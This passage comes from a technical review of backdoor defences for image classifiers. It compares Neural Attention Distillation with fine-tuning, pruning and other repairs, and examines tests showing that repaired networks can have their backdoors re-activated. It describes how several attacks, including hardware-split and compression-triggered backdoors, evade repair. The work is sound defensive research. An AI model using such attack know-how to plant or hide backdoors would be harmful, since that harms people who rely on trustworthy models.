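Architecture also affects how strong the backdoor is before any repair. Wu and colleagues found that attacks whose triggers vary between images, such as SSBA and WaNet, generally worked less well on VGG-19 than on networks with shortcut connections. They suggest that these connections amplify the backdoor as the signal passes through the network. If NAD leaves a lower ASR on VGG-19, the attack may simply have been weaker to begin with.

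### Triggers that resemble the target class

Narcissus was the hardest attack in Abad and colleagues' tests. It leaves all the labels correct, and its trigger is made to resemble features that the network associates with the target class. Abad and colleagues report that on CIFAR-100, the defences with the lowest ASR against such triggers reduced clean accuracy to below 10%. A defence other than NAD achieved the best compromise, with an ASR of about 22% and a clean accuracy of about 53%.

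How well NAD works depends heavily on the attack. On CIFAR-100, convolutional networks treated with NAD had an average ASR of about 25% across all five attacks. If each attack counted equally and the ASR was 1% for BadNets and Blend, the other three attacks would average about 41%. The true weights are somewhat different because Abad and colleagues tested Narcissus at fewer poisoning ratios, but some backdoors clearly remained strong after NAD.

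The attack probably survives because its trigger relies on features of the target class, which a repair must preserve. Silencing a neuron that responds to real images of the class would harm clean accuracy. If so, the backdoor has no separate detector for fine-tuning to disrupt. Abad and colleagues describe the trigger as semantically integrated into the image, which fits this explanation, but they did not trace which neurons it uses.

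If the explanation is right, even a network without a backdoor might sometimes assign these triggered images to the target class. Its ASR would then be higher than the usual 1% for CIFAR-100, and a defence could remove the backdoor completely and still appear to fail. Running the same triggered images through a cleanly trained network would show how much of the remaining ASR is due to the backdoor.

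The older Clean-Label attack is also hard to remove. As a control, Li and colleagues gave the defender the real trigger and retrained the backdoored network on clean images stamped with it, keeping the correct labels. This reduced the ASR of BadNets from 100% to 3.91%, but that of Clean-Label only from 99.21% to 25.23%. NAD reduced the ASR of Clean-Label to 9.18% without access to the trigger.

Clean-Label is therefore hard to remove for more reasons than the defender not knowing the trigger. Li and colleagues suggest that the BadNets backdoor depends on only a few neurons, which retraining can correct, and that combining distorted images with a strong trigger creates a backdoor that is harder to fix. They did not count the neurons involved in either attack. Trojan may survive for a related reason, since its trigger was built from the network's own last layer.

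### Attackers who prepare for NAD

Abad and colleagues found that only about 58% of the papers in their review considered an attacker who knows about the defence and adapts to it. BadNets and Blend were the most common test attacks, and none of the five most common was newer than SIG.

In the original experiments, Li and colleagues tested a mild adaptive attack that moved the BadNets trigger to the centre of the image, and NAD kept the ASR below 6%. They leave more advanced adaptive attacks to future work.

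In the all-target test, where the trigger shifts each image to the next class, NAD lowered the ASR from 79% to 9.7%. The backdoor was stronger than the initial 79% suggests, because the network must recognise the true class to give the next one, and WRN-16-1 recognises about 85% of clean images. An ASR much above 85% would therefore have been hard to reach. The backdoor also has to use the features of every class, which might have tied it closely to normal classification and made it hard to remove, but NAD removed most of it. The final ASR of 9.7% is well above the 2% or so that a clean network would show by chance.

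Attacks that design the trigger around the network's attention are a more serious challenge. *ATTEQ-NN* (2022) presents such an attack and reports that it survives NAD. The trigger lies where the network already responds strongly, so a backdoored network's attention maps can look much like a clean network's, and matching them to a teacher's would then correct little. This may explain part of the failure, but NAD succeeds against the centred trigger, which also overlaps the main object. The attack must therefore have some further advantage, such as stronger links between the trigger and the features in that part of the image.

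### Backdoors that the student does not contain

NAD changes the weights of a network. It has little chance against an attack when the part that matters lies somewhere else.

*HAMLOCK* (2025) divides the backdoor between the network and the hardware that runs it. The network produces an internal signal when the trigger is present, and altered hardware responds by changing the output. NAD has almost no effect on the attack's success because the network's own predictions are normal even on triggered images, so training has no wrong classification to correct. It is much clearer why this attack survives than why SSBA and Blend do.

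NAD could still stop such an attack by disturbing the internal signal. But clean images rarely produce that signal, so training on them does little to change the neurons responsible. NAD has the same limitation with ordinary backdoor neurons, but here it also cannot alter the rest of the attack. The defender would need to check the hardware, or compare its outputs with those of the same network on a trusted machine.

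Other attacks plant backdoors that become active only after the user compresses the network to run faster or fit on a phone. Two common methods are quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits, and pruning, which deletes weights that seem unimportant. Before compression, the network classifies triggered images correctly, so its ASR is as low as a clean network's. Compression then makes small changes to many weights, which activate the backdoor.

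A defender who applies NAD before compression is repairing a network whose backdoor is still inactive. The backdoor causes no visible difference between the teacher and student, and a low ASR after the repair would not show whether the attack works once the network is compressed. NAD might still disrupt the attack by accident, because the backdoor depends on exact weight values that further training changes. This would be more likely with a high learning rate. It would be less likely if the network already fits the clean set, since the weights would then change less. These predictions are based on how the attacks work, and testing them would require compressing networks after the repair.

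Accuracy and ASR measurements apply only to the version of the network that was tested. If a model repaired with NAD will later be compressed, for example by quantisation, researchers need to compress the repaired student before they measure whether the backdoor has survived.

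## Whether alignment does more than plain fine-tuning

The teacher is a fine-tuned copy of the backdoored network, and it might already be good enough to use. Alignment requires a second training run, a second network in memory and a search for a good value of β. It is worthwhile only if the student retains less of the backdoor than the teacher does, or retains the same amount and is more accurate.

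### The baselines in the original experiments

Li and colleagues compared NAD with plain fine-tuning, fine-pruning and mode connectivity repair (MCR), using the same 5% clean set. Fine-pruning deletes neurons that respond weakly to clean images, then fine-tunes the rest. MCR trains a curved path through the space of possible weights, with the backdoored network at both ends, and picks a network partway along it. They also tried fine-tuning with a single kind of image alteration, either Cutout or Mixup (which blends pairs of training images). The table gives averages over the six attacks.

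| Method | ASR | ACC |
|---|---|---|
| no repair | 99.04% | 83.50% |
| plain fine-tuning | 37.36% | 80.61% |
| fine-pruning | 67.00% | 80.50% |
| MCR | 25.59% | 79.81% |
| Mixup alone | 69.69% | 77.92% |
| Cutout alone | 59.80% | 81.46% |
| NAD | 7.22% | 80.83% |

Neural attention distillation (NAD) had a lower attack success rate (ASR) than plain fine-tuning on every attack, by 7 points on SIG and up to 66 points on Clean-Label, and was slightly more accurate on average. Mode connectivity repair (MCR) did slightly better than NAD on BadNets and SIG but much worse on the other four attacks. Giving MCR the fine-tuned copy as one end of its path raised its ASR on all six attacks, so access to a partly cleaned network doesn't help every method.

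Plain fine-tuning used the same crops, flips and Cutout squares as NAD, so these image alterations don't explain NAD's lead. Li and colleagues conclude that an alteration helps only when it produces something like the trigger, but their results for the Blend attack fit this poorly. Mixup left the attack's success rate at 99.11% even though it blends images much as the attack does, while Cutout reduced the rate to 15.30% with small squares that look nothing like the random-noise trigger.

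Li and colleagues chose β separately for each attack but used one set of fine-tuning settings throughout, which favours NAD in the comparison. They also say that fine-pruning was at a disadvantage because the last layer of WRN-16-1 has so few channels that backdoor and ordinary neurons overlap heavily.

The gap between fine-tuning and NAD is smaller in their test with the trigger in the centre of the image, except at full trigger strength, where fine-tuning failed. At the three fainter strengths, fine-tuning left an ASR about 3 to 9 points higher than NAD's. NAD was 0.5 to 1.1 points more accurate at all four strengths.

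### A re-run with a different answer

Xia and colleagues repeated the main comparison on the same architecture for their ARGD paper, and this time plain fine-tuning did almost as well as NAD. The table shows the ASR in the original experiments and in the re-run.

| Attack | Plain fine-tuning | MCR | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 17.18% → 4.56% | 4.65% → 3.12% | 4.77% → 3.62% |
| Trojan | 71.76% → 3.57% | 41.25% → 2.56% | 19.63% → 2.91% |
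| Blend | 36.60% → 3.08% | 64.33% → 70.06% | 4.04% → 2.33% |
| Clean-Label | 75.08% → 11.42% | 32.95% → 16.56% | 9.18% → 9.56% |
| SIG | 9.18% → 9.12% | 1.62% → 3.69% | 2.52% → 11.78% |
| Refool | 14.38% → 5.96% | 8.76% → 8.94% | 3.18% → 4.02% |
| Average | 37.36% → 6.29% | 25.59% → 17.49% | 7.22% → 5.70% |

NAD's average barely changed, while fine-tuning's fell by 31 points. Trojan and Clean-Label account for 22 of those points.

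All three methods did far better against Trojan in the re-run, so the backdoor itself was probably easier to remove. Xia and colleagues poisoned 20% of the data, while Li and colleagues poisoned only 5%, and fine-tuning often works better on heavily poisoned models. The triggers may also have differed, since each group derived its own from a network. Neither paper separates these two possible causes.

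In the re-run, the Clean-Label backdoor was weak before any repair, at 45.94%. Fine-tuning is unlikely to raise it to 75.08%, so the weaker start can account for about 29 of the 64 points between the two fine-tuning results.

Wu and colleagues explain the effect of the poisoning ratio by saying that fine-tuning changes a network more when the network fits clean images less well. The BadNets result is consistent with this. Xia and colleagues doubled the BadNets ratio from 10% to 20%, and their backdoored network was 80.08% accurate, compared with 85.65% in the original experiment. Refool is harder to compare because the original experiment used GTSRB and the re-run used CIFAR-10.

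Blend's result is harder to explain. Its backdoor was also weaker in the re-run, with a starting ASR of 79.42%, but MCR left it almost intact, while fine-tuning reduced its ASR to 3.08%. This suggests that the two groups' fine-tuning runs differed, as well as their backdoors.

One known difference is the length of training. For their fine-tuning baseline, Xia and colleagues trained the teacher for ten epochs beyond its original ten, which fairly matches NAD's two runs. But when Li and colleagues fine-tuned a BadNets model repeatedly, extra rounds brought no improvement, so the added epochs probably don't explain the difference for that attack. They might matter more for Blend, since Li and colleagues did not test repeated fine-tuning on it.

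The learning-rate schedule may also have differed. Both groups started at 0.1, but Xia and colleagues don't say how the rate fell after that. They report that fine-tuning and NAD took six or seven epochs to settle. Under the original schedule, the rate falls to 0.001 by the fifth epoch and 0.0001 by the seventh, so the model should barely change that late. If Xia and colleagues lowered the rate more slowly, fine-tuning would have had more opportunity to disturb the backdoor.

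The SIG result remains unexplained. Fine-tuning left almost exactly the same ASR in both papers, so whatever made it stronger against other attacks had no effect on this one, while the ASR after NAD rose by 9 points. With one run per attack, some of this may be chance.

### The conflict at 1% clean data

The two papers' results differ even more for NAD with 1% of the training data. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the student networks kept most of their accuracy but also much of the backdoor, with an average ASR of 35.93%. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, ASR fell to 6.38% and accuracy to 64.06%.

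A stronger attention penalty or a slower learning rate decay in the re-run would produce this pattern. The slower decay would also fit the better fine-tuning results, although neither paper tests it.

In the re-run, a defender with 500 clean images would have done better with fine-tuning alone. NAD's ASR was 1.4 points lower than fine-tuning's, but its accuracy was 12 points lower, so its DER was 0.818, compared with 0.871 for fine-tuning. With larger clean sets, the two methods were almost equally accurate, and NAD's ASR was 0.5 to 1.5 points lower.

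### Fine-tuning and NAD under one protocol

BackdoorBench allows a better comparison of the two methods because it runs both on the same backdoored networks with fixed settings. According to Wu and colleagues, both methods assume that fine-tuning on clean data can weaken a backdoor.

The table gives ACC and ASR, as percentages, for six cases. The first three come from *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024), which uses the benchmark's default attacks at a 10% poisoning ratio. The other three come from *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023), which shares authors with the benchmark. The 2023 paper's Input-aware and Blend networks were trained with at most 5% of the data poisoned.

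| Attack and dataset | Before repair | Plain fine-tuning | NAD | NAD's advantage in ASR (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 91.32 / 95.03 | 89.96 / 1.48 | 89.87 / 2.14 | −0.66 |
| SIG, CIFAR-10 | 84.48 / 98.27 | 90.80 / 2.37 | 90.02 / 10.66 | −8.29 |
| WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.25 / 89.73 | 93.48 / 17.10 | 93.17 / 22.98 | −5.88 |
| Input-aware, CIFAR-10 | 91.51 / 93.05 | 93.08 / 66.97 | 93.28 / 92.26 | −25.29 |
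| Blend, CIFAR-10 | 93.66 / 94.82 | 93.18 / 83.63 | 93.08 / 66.46 | 17.17 |
| WaNet, GTSRB | 94.76 / 98.32 | 98.36 / 25.14 | 98.37 / 0.20 | 24.94 |

NAD has a lower ASR than fine-tuning in two of the six cases. Averaged over all six, its ASR is 0.3 points lower and its accuracy 0.2 points lower, so alignment barely changes either on average. NAD's lower ASR on Blend is of little practical use, since the trigger still works on two thirds of images. Alignment turns a failed repair into a successful one only for WaNet on GTSRB.

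Six cases are too few to estimate how often NAD wins across the whole benchmark, but they show that its consistent lead in the original experiments doesn't carry over to other networks and settings.

The benchmark's settings may work against NAD. According to Wu and colleagues, the teacher trains for only 10 epochs, while plain fine-tuning, when used as a defence, runs for 100. The student also trains for 100 epochs, but the attention penalty keeps pulling it towards the less-trained teacher. Where long fine-tuning removes the backdoor by itself, as with SIG, this pull could hold the student back. Training the teacher for 100 epochs would be a simple way to test this.

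Results can also differ much more between experimental set-ups than between the two methods. *TARE* reports BadNets results on CIFAR-10 from two set-ups. In BackdoorBench's pipeline, the ASR was 1.5% after fine-tuning and 1.4% after NAD, but in a separate set-up with ResNet-18 and half the poisoning ratio, it was 37% and 48%. Fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all 11 networks in BackdoorBench's pipeline but from only 1 of 8 in the other set-up. NAD did well only in the set-up where fine-tuning did, as one would expect if most of NAD's effect came from training on clean images.

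Results can also vary widely between repeated runs. With 100 clean images per class, *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks through Gradient-Based Model Pruning* reports an ASR of 37.5% ± 21.7 points for NAD on one attack. That clean set is less than half the usual size, but a gap of 17 or 25 points in a single comparison is still weak evidence about which method is better.

The strongest evidence that alignment does more than plain fine-tuning is Huang and colleagues' result against the Clean-Label attack on CIFAR-10, where the student lost a backdoor that fine-tuning had left intact in its teacher.

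Even this doesn't show that the attention maps were responsible, because the penalty also enlarges the student's updates, as a higher learning rate would. Huang and colleagues tested learning rates for fine-tuning that were a factor of ten apart, and a rate between the two highest might have done as well as NAD. The comparison still needs a search over fine-tuning's learning rate as fine as the search over β.

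### Later repair methods

Unlike NAD, most later defenses search for a change to the images or weights that makes the network fail, in the hope that the backdoor will cause the failure, and then repair what they find.

- Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), from *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021), finds the neurons for which a small, worst-case change to the weights most easily causes errors, and removes them.
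- I-BAU alters clean images so that the network misclassifies them, then trains it to classify the altered images correctly, and repeats the two steps.
- FT-SAM is fine-tuning with a different optimiser. Before each update, it moves the weights to a nearby point where the loss is higher and uses the gradient from there.
- Shared adversarial unlearning (SAU) looks for altered images that mislead the original backdoored network and the network under repair in the same way, then trains the latter to stop making those shared errors.
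- BAN multiplies the weights by noise chosen to raise the loss on clean images, then trains the network to give the right labels despite the noise.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *BAN* that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't remove backdoors effectively because clean images don't activate them. This claim is too general, since fine-tuning left an ASR of only 1.48% on BadNets in the benchmark. But it would explain why fine-tuning and NAD are so unreliable, since both can disturb the backdoor only by accident. Xu and colleagues found that their noise makes a backdoored network assign images from every class to the target label, so the backdoor contributes directly to the training loss.

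The experiments with FT-SAM provide a direct comparison on three of the networks above. The table gives ACC and ASR in per cent.

| Method | WaNet, GTSRB | Blend, CIFAR-10 | Input-aware, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain fine-tuning | 98.36 / 25.14 | 93.18 / 83.63 | 93.08 / 66.97 |
| NAD | 98.37 / 0.20 | 93.08 / 66.46 | 93.28 / 92.26 |
| fine-pruning | 98.66 / 1.31 | 93.10 / 9.64 | 93.17 / 26.71 |
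| ANP | 98.21 / 0.10 | 93.24 / 82.26 | 91.06 / 13.31 |
| I-BAU | 87.17 / 10.30 | 86.73 / 1.30 | 91.28 / 22.10 |
| FT-SAM | 98.76 / 0.04 | 91.07 / 8.27 | 93.69 / 6.23 |

FT-SAM is the only method with an ASR below 10% in all three cases, and it loses little accuracy. I-BAU lowers the ASR substantially in every case but also reduces accuracy by about 7 points in two of them. ANP works extremely well against WaNet but is nearly useless against Blend. These figures come from the paper that introduced FT-SAM, so they may favor it.

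Fine-pruning does much better here than in the NAD paper, where it was the weakest of the established methods. PreActResNet-18 has 512 channels in its last layer, eight times as many as WRN-16-1, which fits Li and colleagues' explanation for why fine-pruning failed in their tests. It is still unreliable on the wider network. In the benchmark cases above, it left an ASR of 57.13% on BadNets and 26.20% on SIG, both far higher than with plain fine-tuning.

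Wu and colleagues found that ANP and I-BAU worked relatively well at all five of the benchmark's poisoning ratios, except against a few attacks. The performance of fine-tuning and NAD depended much more on the ratio. ANP may locate stronger backdoors more easily. Against SIG, it removed 328 neurons at a 5% ratio and 466 at 10%.

The defence by Yang and colleagues (2026), which lowers the network's scores for the target class, stands out among newer defences for using a small clean set. It appeared after the 2024 edition of BackdoorBench, so it can't be ranked against FT-SAM or SAU from that benchmark's published results.

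### Clean data, computing time and tuning

All of these methods need some clean images, but some work with fewer than others. The original ANP experiments used from 5,000 images down to 50, although they compared ANP with fine-tuning, fine-pruning and MCR, not with NAD. FT-SAM works less well with very small sets. In *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks through Gradient-Based Model Pruning*, with no more than ten clean images per class, FT-SAM left an ASR of 2% to 11% across four attacks, but accuracy fell to about 40% in three of them. NAD's accuracy was between 69% and 74% in three of the four, but it left two of the backdoors with ASRs of 62% and 84%.

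Alignment adds a modest amount of computation: one forward pass through the teacher for each update of the student. If a backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, an update takes the equivalent of three forward passes in plain fine-tuning and four in NAD. With the original settings, training the teacher takes about 400 updates and training the student another 400, so NAD takes 2.3 times as much computation as fine-tuning alone. In the benchmark, where the teacher's run is short compared with the student's, the ratio is about 1.4.

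FT-SAM needs two gradient calculations per update, so it takes about twice as much computation as fine-tuning for the same number of epochs. ANP's published settings use 2,000 batches of 128 images, about as many images as 100 epochs on a 2,500-image clean set. In the NAD paper, MCR trained its path for 100 epochs and NAD trained its student for 10. On CIFAR-10, all of these runs are too short for computing time to be the deciding factor in choosing a method.

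Tuning adds more computation. Searching over eight values of β, as Gao and colleagues did, means training eight students, which brings the total to about 12 times the computation of one fine-tuning run. The defender also can't tell from the search which student has lost its backdoor. Wu and colleagues found that ANP is also very sensitive to its pruning setting, but their benchmark limits pruning by clean accuracy, which any defender can measure, and allows a relative drop of up to 10%. I-BAU was the least sensitive of the three. ANP also doesn't suit networks without batch normalisation, a common kind of layer that rescales activations.

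### When to choose attention alignment

A defender who can run FT-SAM has little reason to start with NAD. Both use the same inputs, but FT-SAM needs no teacher or β, and it did better in all three cases of the direct comparison. If the defender has only a few dozen clean images and the network has batch normalisation, ANP is the more natural choice.

Alignment is most useful when fine-tuning needs a low learning rate to protect the accuracy of a network that took a long time to train. Fine-tuning at a low rate can leave the backdoor untouched. This happened in Huang and colleagues' Clean-Label runs, but the student still lost the backdoor after alignment. A defender in this position could reasonably add alignment if they have about 5% clean data and enough images to check accuracy across several values of β. With 1% clean data or less, the risk to accuracy is hard to justify.

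NAD doesn't require a teacher made by plain fine-tuning, so a defender could also make a better one with FT-SAM and then align the original network's attention maps with it. Since poor teachers seem to produce worse students, this might help against attacks such as Blend, where plain fine-tuning barely changes the network. But the FT-SAM teacher would already be a repaired network with a low ASR that the defender could use directly, so alignment would again be worthwhile only if the student were better than the teacher.

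## Checking whether the backdoor is gone

A repaired model with good clean accuracy may still contain its backdoor. Checks range from retesting the original trigger to retraining the model briefly on poisoned images. Most require the trigger, and some give alarming results even for networks that never had a backdoor.

### Retesting the known trigger

The most direct check is to measure the attack success rate (ASR) on the original trigger. A defender can do this only after finding poisoned images or catching an attack in progress.

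The ASR after distillation needs to be compared with that of a clean network. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested a clean ResNet-18 with 95.07% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its ASR was between 0.57% and 0.90% for four triggers. An ASR of 2% would therefore be slightly high for this network, but about what one would expect from the less accurate WRN-16-1.

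An ASR also applies to only one version of the trigger. In Min and colleagues' Blend attack, the pattern had a strength of 0.1 during training and 0.2 at test time. A defender who copied the trigger from the poisoned training images would test a weaker attack than the real one. Trying several strengths and positions takes little extra work.

R-Acc also needs a baseline from a clean network, because a trigger pattern that covers the whole image can make the object harder for any network to recognise. If the clean network misclassifies the same triggered images, the backdoor isn't the cause of those errors.

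### Inspecting attention maps

Li and colleagues propose judging a repair by eye from attention maps. They compute the maps for a triggered image, so this check also requires the trigger. They use the same squared-sum operator that NAD uses in training, and check whether the response in the trigger's area has disappeared.

Their own examples show that the maps can be misleading. For BadNets, the deepest maps of the networks repaired by fine-tuning, MCR and NAD all show almost no response in the trigger's corner, but fine-tuning left an ASR of 17.18%, while the other two methods each left less than 5%. For Clean-Label, Li and colleagues judged that only MCR and NAD had drawn the response away from the trigger. MCR's ASR was still 32.95%, slightly higher than the 29.88% left by fine-pruning, whose map looked worse.

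An attention map of a single image can't show how often the trigger works. Blend, SIG and WaNet triggers also spread across the whole image, so there is no particular area to inspect.

Attention maps also pool across channels, so a map can look normal while individual channels still respond to the trigger. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) displays the channels separately, sorted by how strongly the trigger changed them in the backdoored network. Many of the same channels still responded strongly in the repaired network. This display is more informative than an attention map, but it requires both the trigger and the original backdoored network.

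### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender who doesn't have the trigger can try to reconstruct it. Neural Cleanse (2019) searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model classify images from other classes as a given class. It repeats the search for every class and treats any class with an unusually small pattern as the backdoor's likely target.

Such a search can miss a working backdoor. Zhu and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to repair seven backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. For Blend, the low-frequency attack, SSBA and WaNet, the ASR was the same after repair as before, between 97.07% and 99.76%. This is probably because the search flagged no class and the method therefore left the networks unchanged. If so, a defender relying on the search would have accepted four networks with working backdoors.

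Training a network against a reconstructed trigger can also suppress the original trigger even when the two don't fully match. In one experiment by Min and colleagues, BTI, a newer method that trains this way, reduced the ASR to below 3% for all four attacks. A little training on poisoned images then brought the backdoors back. Min and colleagues conclude that current methods do not recover every feature of a trigger.

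A check can also detect a backdoor that isn't there. Any network can misclassify adversarial examples, which are images with small changes computed to fool it. A search for a pattern that produces the target label may find such a change instead of a backdoor trigger.

### Searching along a backdoor direction

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) is a separate study from the *SoK* comparison, which Abad also led. It looks for other image changes that have the same internal effect as the trigger. It first measures that effect as a direction in feature space. An image's features are the numbers that a network computes just before its final classification layer, and ResNet-18 computes 512 of them for each image.

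The researcher takes clean images that the network classifies correctly, adds the trigger to copies of them, and averages the features of each group. The backdoor direction is the difference between the averages, scaled to length 1:

d = (μ_triggered − μ_clean) / ‖μ_triggered − μ_clean‖

Abad and colleagues tested whether this direction matters by moving the features of 100 clean images along it in a BadNets network. The average probability of the target label rose from about 7% to about 90% after 60% of the shift that the trigger causes, and to nearly 100% after the full shift.

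They then search for a new perturbation for each image x by maximising

J(x) = −CE(x, target) + w ⟨φ(x), d⟩

CE is the cross-entropy for the target label, so the first part pushes the search towards images that the network assigns to that label. φ(x) is the image's feature vector, and the second part pushes the search towards images whose features lie further along d. The weight w is 1. The search starts from the image plus a little random noise and takes 200 steps, changing each pixel value by 2/255 per step. It keeps every value within a fixed limit of the original. For the tests before repair, the limit was 32/255, about an eighth of the full brightness range.

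The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the training data poisoned. Each figure is the percentage of images assigned to the target label. The last column is for an ordinary adversarial search towards the target label, with the same budget but without the backdoor direction.

| Attack | Original trigger: before / after NAD | Search along d: before / after NAD | Ordinary search before NAD |
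|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.30 / 8.92 | 99.78 / 63.38 | 99.89 |
| Blend | 83.98 / 7.86 | 99.53 / 79.11 | 99.67 |
| WaNet | 60.29 / 10.37 | 100 / 68.06 | 100 |
| Input-aware | 88.32 / 10.43 | 92.36 / 85.02 | 93.63 |

NAD appears to have stopped the original triggers completely. The attack success rate after NAD was about 10%, but clean networks in the same study have a similar rate, evidently because the count includes images of the target class. The new perturbations still work on most images after NAD, and they succeed 74% to 87% of the time after BAN. Abad and colleagues conclude that these defences remove the trigger but leave the backdoor.

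This version of NAD was unusual. Its teacher was a clean network trained on the unpoisoned dataset, which a defender would not have, and its attention loss had a weight of 0.5, compared with BackdoorBench's defaults of 500 and 1,000. Unless the code scales the loss very differently, the training was little more than plain fine-tuning. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well attention alignment performs at its usual strength.

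The budget for the tests after NAD is also unclear. The main text gives 32/255 for the earlier tests, while the appendix gives 8/255 as the default. At 8/255, the ordinary search fooled the input-aware network on only 22.34% of images before repair. A success rate of 85.02% after NAD would be surprisingly high at that budget, so 32/255 is more likely.

### The missing clean control

Abad and colleagues tested only the original triggers on networks that never had a backdoor. They did not run their search on these networks, so the 63% to 85% success rates after NAD have no baseline. A clean network might give similar figures.

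This is a serious possibility because, before repair, the ordinary search did as well as the search along the backdoor direction, or slightly better. The ordinary search finds adversarial examples, which also exist for clean networks.

Abad and colleagues recognise that an ordinary search for perturbations may reach the target label without using the backdoor. They argue that following the direction d ensures that their perturbations use it, and show that these perturbations move the features further along d than ordinary ones do. But their search rewards this movement, so the result doesn't confirm that the perturbations use the backdoor.

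The direction d may also not be specific to the backdoor. Abad and colleagues found that moving along d greatly raises the final layer's score for the target class (class 0) and hardly changes the other scores. Features of genuine class 0 images should also raise that score, so d may represent evidence for class 0 as much as evidence of the trigger. Their formal definition of the backdoor region has the same ambiguity, because it includes all features that the network assigns to class 0, even those of genuine class 0 images.

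They also argue that alternative triggers must exist because a network compresses many possible inputs into fewer features. ResNet-18 reduces the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image to 512 features, so many different changes to the image can shift the features in the same way, but this is equally true of a clean network.

The results show that a low ASR on the original trigger doesn't make a model resistant to other perturbations. If the budgets were the same, the results also suggest that repair made the search harder, since success fell by 7 points for the input-aware attack and 36 for BadNets. They can't show how much of the remaining vulnerability comes from the backdoor.

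The practical threat also differs. An ordinary trigger works on any image without further calculation, whereas these perturbations require a separate search for each image and access to the network's weights. An attacker with that access can usually fool a clean network too. Abad and colleagues say that a single perturbation that works across many images and models would be stronger evidence, but they leave the search for one to future work.

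### Re-activating the original trigger

Zhu and colleagues come closer to such a test. They keep the original trigger and add one small perturbation, the same for every image, that makes the trigger work again. They fit the perturbation using 1,000 triggered images and limit it to 5% of the brightness range, or about 13/255.

The tests cover three kinds of attacker. A white-box attacker can read the repaired network's weights. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the scores, with up to 10,000 queries per image. A transfer attacker has no access to the repaired network, but repairs copies of the backdoored network with other defences and fits the perturbation to those copies. The transfer tests limit the total size of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel.

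The table gives the ASR after NAD, in per cent, for PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning.

| Attack | Original trigger | White-box | Black-box | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.96 | 94.78 | 49.66 | 98.42 |
| Blend | 47.64 | 99.82 | 14.14 | 99.98 |
| Input-aware | 0.92 | 93.80 | 70.44 | 99.98 |
| Low-frequency | 75.47 | 99.41 | 17.01 | 99.84 |
| SSBA | 70.77 | 99.72 | 88.53 | 99.38 |
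| Trojan | 5.77 | 96.38 | 60.87 | 99.09 |
| WaNet | 0.73 | 96.21 | 77.65 | 99.86 |
| Average | 29.04 | 97.16 | 54.04 | 99.51 |

The white-box and transfer attacks succeeded almost every time, even where NAD had reduced the ASR to below 2%. The black-box attack was less reliable, and on the Blend and low-frequency backdoors it did much worse than the unmodified trigger.

Unlike Abad and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues also ran the white-box and black-box attacks on clean networks. The table compares the ASRs, averaged over all backdoor attacks and, for the repaired networks, also over all defences.

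| Network and data | White-box: clean / repaired | Black-box: clean / repaired |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00 / 93.92 | 56.98 / 59.93 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76 / 71.04 | 14.02 / 40.81 |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 53.33 / 67.14 | 50.87 / 61.81 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80 / 85.15 | 43.60 / 51.04 |

Most of the apparent re-activation on CIFAR-10 also occurs in clean networks, which have no backdoor. The white-box attack's average success rate against NAD-repaired networks is 97.16%, 12 points higher than against clean networks, while the black-box attack's average is 54.04%, 3 points lower than against clean networks. The gap is clearest on Tiny ImageNet, where repaired networks were about 31 points more vulnerable to the white-box attack. Repaired networks were consistently easier to attack, which suggests that part of the backdoor remains, but much less than the raw success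 rates imply.

The main comparison has no clean baseline for the transfer results. These results also seem to contain a copying error, because all seven transfer figures for FT-SAM are identical to the white-box figures for I-BAU, though the NAD column is unaffected.

Given these controls, a clean network would likely also fail Abad and colleagues' test on most images, although the networks and starting images differ. On CIFAR-10, a single perturbation of 13/255, added to triggered images, fooled clean networks 85% of the time. Abad and colleagues' test allows a separate perturbation of up to 32/255 for each image, which should be easier to find.

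Zhu and colleagues offer a second measure, the backdoor existence coefficient, which ranges from 0 for a clean network to 1 for the backdoored network. They select the neurons that respond to the trigger and measure how closely their activations in the repaired network resemble those in the backdoored one. The coefficient stayed high after repairs that had brought the ASR close to zero, and in most cases the backdoor was easier to re-activate in networks with a higher coefficient.

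A high coefficient doesn't prove that the backdoor survived, because a repaired network starts with the backdoored network's weights and the two may remain similar in ways unrelated to the trigger. Measuring the same coefficient for neurons that don't respond to the trigger would show how much of the similarity comes from these shared starting weights.

### Relearning after a few training steps

Min and colleagues test for traces of the backdoor by training the repaired network for five more epochs on a small, mostly clean dataset. On CIFAR-10, this dataset has 1,000 images, of which 5 are poisoned for BadNets, 1 for Blend, 10 for SSBA and 2 for Clean-Label. A clean network learns little of the backdoor from so few poisoned images, so a repaired network that quickly regains a high attack success rate (ASR) must have kept something that makes the backdoor easier to learn.

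They did not test NAD, so it is still unknown whether a few training steps restore a backdoor that NAD has removed. The table gives the ASR before and after retraining for a clean network and several repairs, using ResNet-18 with 5% of the original training data poisoned. FST fine-tunes the network after reinitialising its final layer. "Exact repair" means fine-tuning on images with the real trigger and correct labels.

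| Network | BadNets | Blend | SSBA | Clean-Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 0.57 → 0.20 | 0.90 → 8.12 | 0.61 → 1.26 | 0.81 → 1.33 |
| exact repair | 0.94 → 1.08 | 3.37 → 4.93 | 0.53 → 2.47 | 0.52 → 0.41 |
| ANP | 4.24 → 100 | 0.30 → 54.93 | 0.44 → 82.74 | 0.92 → 97.92 |
| I-BAU | 1.61 → 100 | 5.77 → 100 | 1.63 → 93.99 | 2.49 → 99.29 |
| FT-SAM | 2.14 → 100 | 2.01 → 78.93 | 4.80 → 72.20 | 3.14 → 97.91 |
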